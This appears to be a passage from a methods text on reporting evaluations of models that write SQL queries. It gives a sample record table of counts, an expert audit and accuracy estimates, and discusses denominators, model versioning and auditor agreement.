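Readers can apply any of these corrections themselves if an evaluation publishes the necessary counts. A complete record of the librarians' run might look like this:

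| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion at each stage | Parses: PostgreSQL's parser accepts the query. Runs: it finishes on the test database within ten seconds without an error. Right: an expert confirms that it answers the request |
| Counts | 10,000 requests, 1,000 timeouts, 9,000 queries, 8,100 parsed, 5,400 ran |
| Retries | One attempt per request, with no error messages returned to the model |
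| Extraction | The first fenced block, or the whole reply if it has none |
| Versions | Model name and date of use, database version, grammar and evaluation script |
| Averaging | Every request counts equally |
| Audit | 50 random queries that ran, 33 right; 30 random queries that did not run, none right |
| Auditors | Two database experts, working separately; they agreed on 46 of the first 50, and a third expert settled the other four |
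| Estimate | 39.6% of queries, standard error 4.0 points; 35.6% of requests |

The last row has two rates because one treats timeouts as failures and the other excludes them. A reader needs the counts to convert between them. The standard error also assumes that every query that failed to run was wrong, so the record should include the audit of rejected queries.

For models they reached through an online service, Zhou and colleagues recorded the model name, query date and, where available, the decoding settings, because the provider can change the model. They also list denominators for each language and model, and publish both the pair-weighted and the task-weighted averages. An evaluation that uses a correction should also report, for each model, the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of expert labels used to estimate each.

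The auditors' agreement needs to be measured before they discuss their differences, because every method here treats the expert verdicts as true. If the auditors accepted one in ten of the incorrect queries that run, the estimate would be two points too high, and the standard error would not reflect this. Merad and colleagues list expert disagreement as a problem their software does not yet handle.
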